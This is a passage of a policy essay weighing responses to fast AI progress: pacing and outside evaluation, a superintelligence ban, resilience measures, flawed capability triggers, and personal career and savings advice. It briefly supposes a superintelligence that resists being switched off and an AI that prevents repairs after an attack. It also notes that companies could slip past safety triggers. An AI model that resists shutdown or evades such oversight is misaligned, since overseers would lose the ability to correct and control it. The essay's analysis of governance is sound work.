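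Much of the criticism concerns who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf doubted that the industry should regulate itself. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that the only thing Anthropic had committed to do alone was to let others watch it, and that slowing down always depended on somebody else.

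That was a fair criticism in September, and Anthropic's record gave it some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists the complaints of Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin objected that a revision of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

Slowing down now could make the fastest period more manageable, but MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that speeding up work on algorithms could too. It could leave fewer improvements to find later, so the intelligence explosion would start sooner but be less abrupt. The idea is clever, but it would be a bad bet for anyone unsure of the growth models. If the supply of improvements is much larger than MacAskill and Moorhouse think, the explosion would start sooner and still be as abrupt, and the algorithmic discoveries could not be undone.

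### What companies and governments did next

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's September essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. According to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he also said OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a documented argument that something is safe enough, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Amodei had said some kinds of cooperation between competitors would need the government's help with competition law, but Altman didn't think companies had to wait for that help.

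Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

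OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. But leading companies kept releasing advanced models during the autumn, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

METR's review of Anthropic supports letting evaluators into companies, because it showed that outsiders can learn a good deal there. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable, but it could remove sensitive information, and that exception covered most of METR's best evidence. A law could give a regulator bound to secrecy access to the full evidence, which would be hard to arrange voluntarily.

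On 30 November Anthropic unilaterally postponed the initial training of its next model from November to at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI. Amodei called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

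Six weeks without progress matters less given how much the company had sped up. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as about 87 weeks used to. Investors didn't seem worried, since the company's shares rose almost 16% that day, though there may have been other reasons for the rise.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes principles for a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block training or deployment. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one.

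The waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so a company could complete at most four to six generations a year. Growth could still be very fast, and a company might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable". The legislation would have to limit the total improvement over a period as well as each step.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day, calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports them as saying that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future. Under their plan,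 the companies would agree on the limits among themselves, whereas Amodei would have the law set them. Diario TI notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Other critics think pacing is not enough. thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe competent engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If alignment is much harder than that, a few extra months will not solve it, and Anthropic makes things worse by encouraging others to race. This disagreement seems more important than the one about how many weeks to wait, because a year's delay could be very valuable if Amodei is right but may bring little benefit if alignment needs an idea that nobody is close to having.

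### Proposals for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Hinton and Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had made a more detailed proposal earlier that year in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to prevent AI that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, but allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these. His measures include capping the training of any model at 10^27 arithmetic operations. Researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much stricter limit of 10^24 in a draft treaty published in November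 2025. The treaty would also require countries to track advanced chips and restrict research that makes AI training more efficient.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit developing or deploying superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency.

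Supporters of the October statement don't need to list the dangers of superintelligence, because developers would have to show that it is safe. They can also argue that governments can lift a ban that proves unnecessary, but might not be able to switch off a superintelligence that resists them if it turns out to be dangerous in ways nobody foresaw.

Amodei calls even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first, and he takes the lost benefits seriously, as his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, answered the point about competition by saying that China is worried too and that it is too early to give up on an international agreement. His reply supports trying to negotiate, but it doesn't show that negotiations will succeed.

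A ban also needs a definition that inspectors can apply before anyone has built a banned system. Nobody can test whether a system greatly outperforms people in almost every field until it exists. Limits on computing power avoid this difficulty, but they go out of date as developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a model that now requires 10^27 operations would need only 10^24 in a little over six years. That explains why the proposed treaty would restrict research on efficiency, although such research would be harder to police than large data centres.

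A ban on superintelligence that lasts until scientists agree it is safe might never end. People still disagree about the safety of nuclear power after seventy years of running reactors, and they would have no experience of running a superintelligence.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, oppose policies that make sense only if superintelligence is close. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone depending on the same few systems. They instead recommend building resilience through measures that limit the damage from unexpected events and help people recover.

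Many of these measures have little to do with AI models. A company that trains a model can't easily tell whether a customer who asks for a polite email is a salesman or a fraudster. But a bank can stop a fraudulent payment, and an email provider can filter a fraudulent message, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. All of these measures would be useful even if AI progress stopped.

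The best argument for these measures is that people who disagree about timing can support them. Someone who thinks superintelligence is five years away and someone who thinks it is fifty years away can both back the same repairs to hospital computer systems. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the United States now has a national policy on nucleic acid screening, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can simply buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing ultraviolet light that kills germs in indoor air and stockpiling better protective equipment. Both would work against many diseases that nobody has identified yet.

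However, resilience only helps if somebody survives to recover. A power company that has planned for blackouts can restore the supply after a cyberattack, but its plans would help much less against an AI system that anticipated and prevented the repairs. Defences can also be slower than attacks. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself, whereas people have to make and administer each dose of a vaccine. If AI speeds up the design of both equally, the virus may still gain an advantage.

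### Which plans can survive a mistake?

Each of these plans could fail because somebody got a date wrong, overlooked a danger or made a choice that nobody could undo.

| Proposal | Does it need a correct date? | Does it need a list of dangers? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare in advance | No exact year, but it needs roughly the right order of events | Yes, except for general improvements such as better-informed officials | Plans are easy to change, treaties and precedents are not |
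| Watch and pace | No, if the warning comes in time | No, but it needs a good measure of capability | Yes, though nobody can recover the lost time |
| Prohibit | Only that the ban starts early enough | No, but it needs a definition that inspectors can check | Yes in law, though the conditions for lifting it may be hard to meet |
| Build resilience | No, though defences take time to build | Partly, since each defence suits a family of threats | Mostly, but nobody can recall an openly released model |

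Forecasters disagree widely about when superintelligence will arrive, but none of the proposals depends on knowing the year. They all take time, however, and a country that starts writing emergency plans or negotiating a ban only when its auditors report an intelligence explosion will be too late.

The measures are easier to combine than their supporters' disagreements might suggest. Outside audits and incident reports would help with deciding when to slow down, checking compliance with a ban or repairing a weakness in the banking system. They cost less than a pause, and a government can abolish them later. The choices are harder when one measure interferes with another. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to be spread widely so that nobody depends on a few companies, but a treaty that tracks advanced chips would be much harder to enforce if thousands of organisations were training powerful models.

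### When the alarm measures the wrong thing

Chan and colleagues' plan and several others depend on a trigger, a measurement used to decide when to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance to treat an intelligence explosion as having begun once AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that people would otherwise get used to each small advance and never decide that anything serious was happening. An agreed trigger helps prevent this, but it works only for dangers that arise along with the ability it measures.

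OpenAI's proposed measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Suppose regulators require a safety review for any new model with a perplexity below 8. A company has a model at 9 and trains it to reason step by step before it answers. The model becomes far better at science and at planning cyberattacks, but its measured perplexity stays at 9, so there is no review.

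Something like this has already happened with Chollet's ARC puzzles, where the breakthrough came from o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason in this way. According to Diario TI, Pachocki himself admitted that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests, which helps, but someone has to devise those tests too.

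Waiting until AI does half the research work has a similar weakness. The attack on Hugging Face came in July 2026, a month before Anthropic's measure of how much of its research AI does reached 26%. That measure comes from a different company, but a government waiting for the halfway threshold would probably not yet have acted.

One remedy is to add a trigger that pauses development when a model surprises its developer. Before testing a model, a company could give its auditors a written list of the abilities it expected the model to have, with probabilities. If the model did something important that was missing from the list, or that the company had thought very unlikely, development would pause until somebody could explain it. Nobody would have to name the ability in advance, but the auditors would still have to notice it. They would also need to score the predictions for precision, because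 a company could otherwise avoid a pause by writing a long, vague list.

### Work, study and savings

Advice for individuals is much less careful than advice for governments. Much of it lists safe jobs without giving any reason to think they are safe, though a few writers do give reasons. Nobody has yet been able to compare people who followed such advice with people who ignored it.

In *How not to lose your job to AI* (2025), written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd observes that automating part of a job can make the rest of it more valuable. When cash machines took over some of bank tellers' work, American banks opened more branches, and the number of tellers kept rising for years. Todd therefore recommends skills that AI is bad at, skills needed to put AI to use, and skills that produce things people would buy much more of if they were cheaper. He suggests caution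 about very long training, such as a medical degree, because the work may have changed by the end.

The general advice about skills seems better than the warning about training. Someone who learns to manage a building site or run a clinic has a useful skill under most forecasts. Giving up medicine at 18 makes sense only if AI will fairly soon replace doctors rather than help them. Experts in the forecasting surveys disagree by decades about that, and hospitals have been slow to adopt much simpler technology. A student who wants to be a doctor could still choose a course whose early years would be useful in other careers.

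AI researchers have a particular reason to act early, because they will lose most of their influence once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that companies currently depend on these researchers, who could refuse as a group to work for any company that crossed certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse advise others to vote for responsible candidates and choose AI products from responsible companies, though one customer has far less influence than one of a few thousand researchers.

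Forecasts about AI give people reasons both to save more and to save less. If wages fall and governments don't redistribute income, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect most income to go to people who own capital and land, which is a reason to save more and to own shares. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2024), explain why some people might save less. People who expect to be much richer soon have less need for savings, and people who expect humanity to die out soon don't expect to live to spend them. If enough people believed either, interest rates would rise as borrowers competed for scarcer savings. Interest rates are therefore some evidence of what investors expect, but a worker can't use them to work out which future to plan for.

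A worker who doesn't know how soon superintelligence will emerge could avoid mistakes that would be hard to undo. Six months' living costs in an accessible account would help her through unemployment whether AI caused it or not, and she can spend the money later if she doesn't need it. Stopping pension contributions is riskier. Suppose she stops paying in £200 a month at 30 because she expects superintelligence to make pensions pointless, then starts again at 40 when it hasn't. If the money would have grown by 4% a year after inflation, she will have about £77,000 less at 65.
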